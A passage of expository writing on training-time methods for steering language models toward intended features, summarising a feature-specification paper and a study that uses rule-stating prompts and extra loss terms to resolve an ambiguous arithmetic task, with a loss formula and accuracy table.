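Another approach is to tell the model during training what to rely on. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) train models on instructions to focus on or ignore a named feature. In their controlled datasets, the misleading feature is independent of the right answer. The model is trained to give the right answer when told to ignore that feature, and the answer the feature suggests when told to focus on it. They report that this works even for features that didn't appear in training. But the order of nouns carries meaning in English, so the method would need a subtler instruction than "ignore the order of the nouns".

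In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to repairing a position cue. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 200 examples, each with two input numbers and an answer. Adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second always gave the answer, as in 10, 14 and 12. Because both rules fit every example, the data couldn't determine which one the model should learn. Inputs such as 17 and 5 distinguish the rules, since the first gives 19 and the second gives 3.

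Their training method adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

loss = L₀ + λ × (L₊ − γ × L₋).

L₀ is the loss on the plain example. L₊ is the loss when the prompt also states the intended rule, such as "use the first number", and L₋ is the loss when it states the wrong rule. λ and γ set the strength of each term. Because L₋ is subtracted, training rewards the model for failing to produce the answer when the prompt states the wrong rule. The test prompts state neither rule.

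| Training | Correct when the first number is intended | Correct when the second number is intended |
|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended rule added to each prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both extra loss terms | 96.3% | 100% |

With plain examples, the model's answers always followed one of the two rules, and it preferred the first number about two times in three. Just adding the rule to the training prompts didn't reliably change what the model did when the rule was absent from the prompt, but the extra loss terms almost completely determined which number it used.

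The first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the model may have learned to choose by script instead of position. Gao and colleagues varied the script to see whether either description of the rule would work, and both did. Testing the trained model with the scripts swapped would show which cue it had learned.
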